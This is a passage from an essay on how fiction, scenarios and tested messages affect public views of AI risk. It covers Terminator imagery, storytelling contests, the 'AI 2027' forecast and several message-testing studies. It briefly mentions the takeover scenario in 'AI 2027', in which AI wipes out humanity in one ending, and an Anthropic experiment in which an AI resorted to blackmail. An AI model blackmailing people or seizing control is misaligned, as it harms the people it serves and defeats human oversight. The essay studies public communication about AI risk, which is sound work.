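More accurate pictures of AI are worth having for their own sake, but they may not change many opinions. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, pictures of Skynet and Ultron seemed to affect opinions only when they appeared beside a threatening text. Removing a picture of the Terminator might therefore make a written warning slightly less persuasive.

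Chubb and two colleagues interviewed 25 academics about the stories told about AI. The academics thought most of these stories presented AI either as a "silver bullet" for political problems or as a threat, and they wanted realistic stories about its everyday uses and its effects on different groups of people. Chubb gives the example of Ai-Da, a humanoid robot artist that appeared before the House of Lords in October 2022. When the robot powered down, reports described it as having "fallen asleep". Chubb writes that experts think we should be hearing from the roboticists instead.

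These interviews record only what academics believe the public hears. One participant's remark that "no-one likes a boring story" also suggests why the realistic stories are missing.

The Future of Life Institute has used prizes to encourage more hopeful stories about AI. Scientific American describes its Worldbuilding Competition, in which teams invented futures with friendly AI. In one, a central AI shares out goods fairly, and in another, people belong to digital nations without borders. The institute also helped to set up the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest for television scripts about fair uses of AI. The script that won the first scriptwriting contest, in 2022, is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally, but the story still depends on something going wrong, in this case a murder that shakes the residents.

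If the imagination gap comes from a shortage of hopeful stories, such contests might help to close it. But it is less clear that they help people who warn about rogue AI, since a viewer who can picture a happy town run by AI may become less worried. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's work on futures, would reply that people need to imagine risks in order to prevent them, and good outcomes in order to steer towards them.

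*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) questions the common assumption among scholars of science fiction that the genre helps people think critically about technology. It looks at how writers portrayed machine learning over about ten years, and how often they left it out, and asks whether science fiction is sometimes "an especially bad" setting for such thinking. If so, more stories might not help and could spread new misunderstandings, even if they end hopefully.

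One way to reduce that risk is to publish a story with a reply. Issues in Science and Technology's *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind* describes Future Tense Fiction, a series begun in 2016 that commissions stories about the near future and asks experts to respond to each. Yglesias suggests doing this on a larger scale with a film of Isaac Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel*, so that journalists could explain why the Three Laws of Robotics wouldn't work.

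There is some evidence that stories can make a distant risk feel closer. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people wrote stories with an AI system about their own lives under different government policies. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding, and another, with 894, was about protecting satellites from hackers. The table compares people who wrote these stories with people who read an expert's story on the same subject and with people who wrote about something unrelated. Differences are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

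| Outcome | Subject | Compared with reading an expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Science funding | +0.36 | +0.80 |
| How close the risk felt | Satellite security | +0.38 | +0.90 |
| Attitudes to policy | Science funding | +0.16 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Attitudes to policy | Satellite security | +0.54 | +0.67 |

The risks felt closer in both experiments, but attitudes to policy changed much more for satellites than for science funding. A personal story might therefore help with people who think an AI takeover is a century away, though nobody in these experiments wrote about a takeover. Film-makers can make little use of this result because they can't write a different script for each viewer.

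### A forecast written as a story

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors, combines a story with a forecast. It follows an invented AI company whose systems take over AI research and become superintelligent. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity.

The story form helped *AI 2027* reach people who would not have read a technical forecast. Vice President J. D. Vance, for example, said in an interview that he had read it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) agree that it won media attention but doubt that this led the public to act. They argue that people underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps multiplying, so a scenario built on it "feels" unrealistic and is easy to dismiss. That is plausible, but they did not test it on readers of *AI 2027*.

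*AI 2027* is fiction in form, since its company and events are invented. This form has drawbacks, because each added detail makes the whole sequence less likely, and readers may remember the ending better than the uncertainty. Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025) defend this kind of writing in *A Medium Scenario*, which responds to *AI 2027*'s call for alternatives. In their scenario, AI falls short of superintelligence. They wanted to illustrate a plausible future so that people could identify threats and prepare for them. They did not aim to predict the future exactly, and they expected to get details wrong.

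A dated scenario also has an advantage over a film because readers can check its early predictions against events and lower their confidence in the rest if those fail. Viewers don't generally judge the *Terminator* films by whether a nuclear war happened on 29 August 1997, the date given in the story.

### What the message tests varied

Researchers ran several tests of messages about AI risk in 2025 and 2026. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best overall and those about existential risk did worst, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked existential risk fourth of the six themes.

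This is a reason to talk about jobs first, but it doesn't show that warnings of extinction fail. When people have to choose between messages, one must come last even if all are persuasive. A campaigner who follows the ranking and leaves out extinction also avoids the question about *The Terminator*, but doesn't discuss the danger that worries them most.

Hou and colleagues mainly tested human-like wording, but they also gave 97 people three alarming articles, including one about Anthropic's blackmail experiment. Afterwards these readers viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. It was unclear whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI. The result on safety testing is also less certain than it looks, because the readers answered different questions before and after the reading.

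In a pilot Wilson reports, 79% of people said they had become more concerned after spending an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. But people who have just read a warning may guess which answer the researcher hopes for and give it.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages. One, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, was a vivid scenario of the near future, and another was an ordinary news article about AI safety. Of these tests, this one came closest to comparing a story with an argument. But the passages also differed in author and subject, so the survey could not show whether storytelling caused any difference in the experts' reactions.

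| Test | Participants | What differed between messages | Reference to fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Theme and style of argument | Not varied |
| Hou and colleagues | 815 Americans | Human-like wording, plus a separate set of warnings | Not varied |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 Americans and Britons | Headlines about extinction, present harms or benefits | Not varied |
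| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | AI experts | Four passages by different authors | Not varied on its own |
| Engagious | Focus groups, not randomised | Warnings by executives or a real attack | Added together with the attack |

None of the randomised tests varied only a reference to fiction, so the advice to reject, accept or briefly admit the comparison rests on judgement. One of skluug's readers urged campaigners to test such assumptions in focus groups. Another doubted that this would help with well-informed audiences, because they usually say in conversation whether an argument makes sense to them.

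An experiment could separate the effects of the two changes that Engagious made together. Researchers could randomly assign readers to one of four versions of an interview with a scientist, varying whether the scientist admits that the danger sounds like a film and whether the scientist describes the attack on Hugging Face. It would be worth testing the public separately from engineers and policy staff, because an admission that wins over one group might put off the other.
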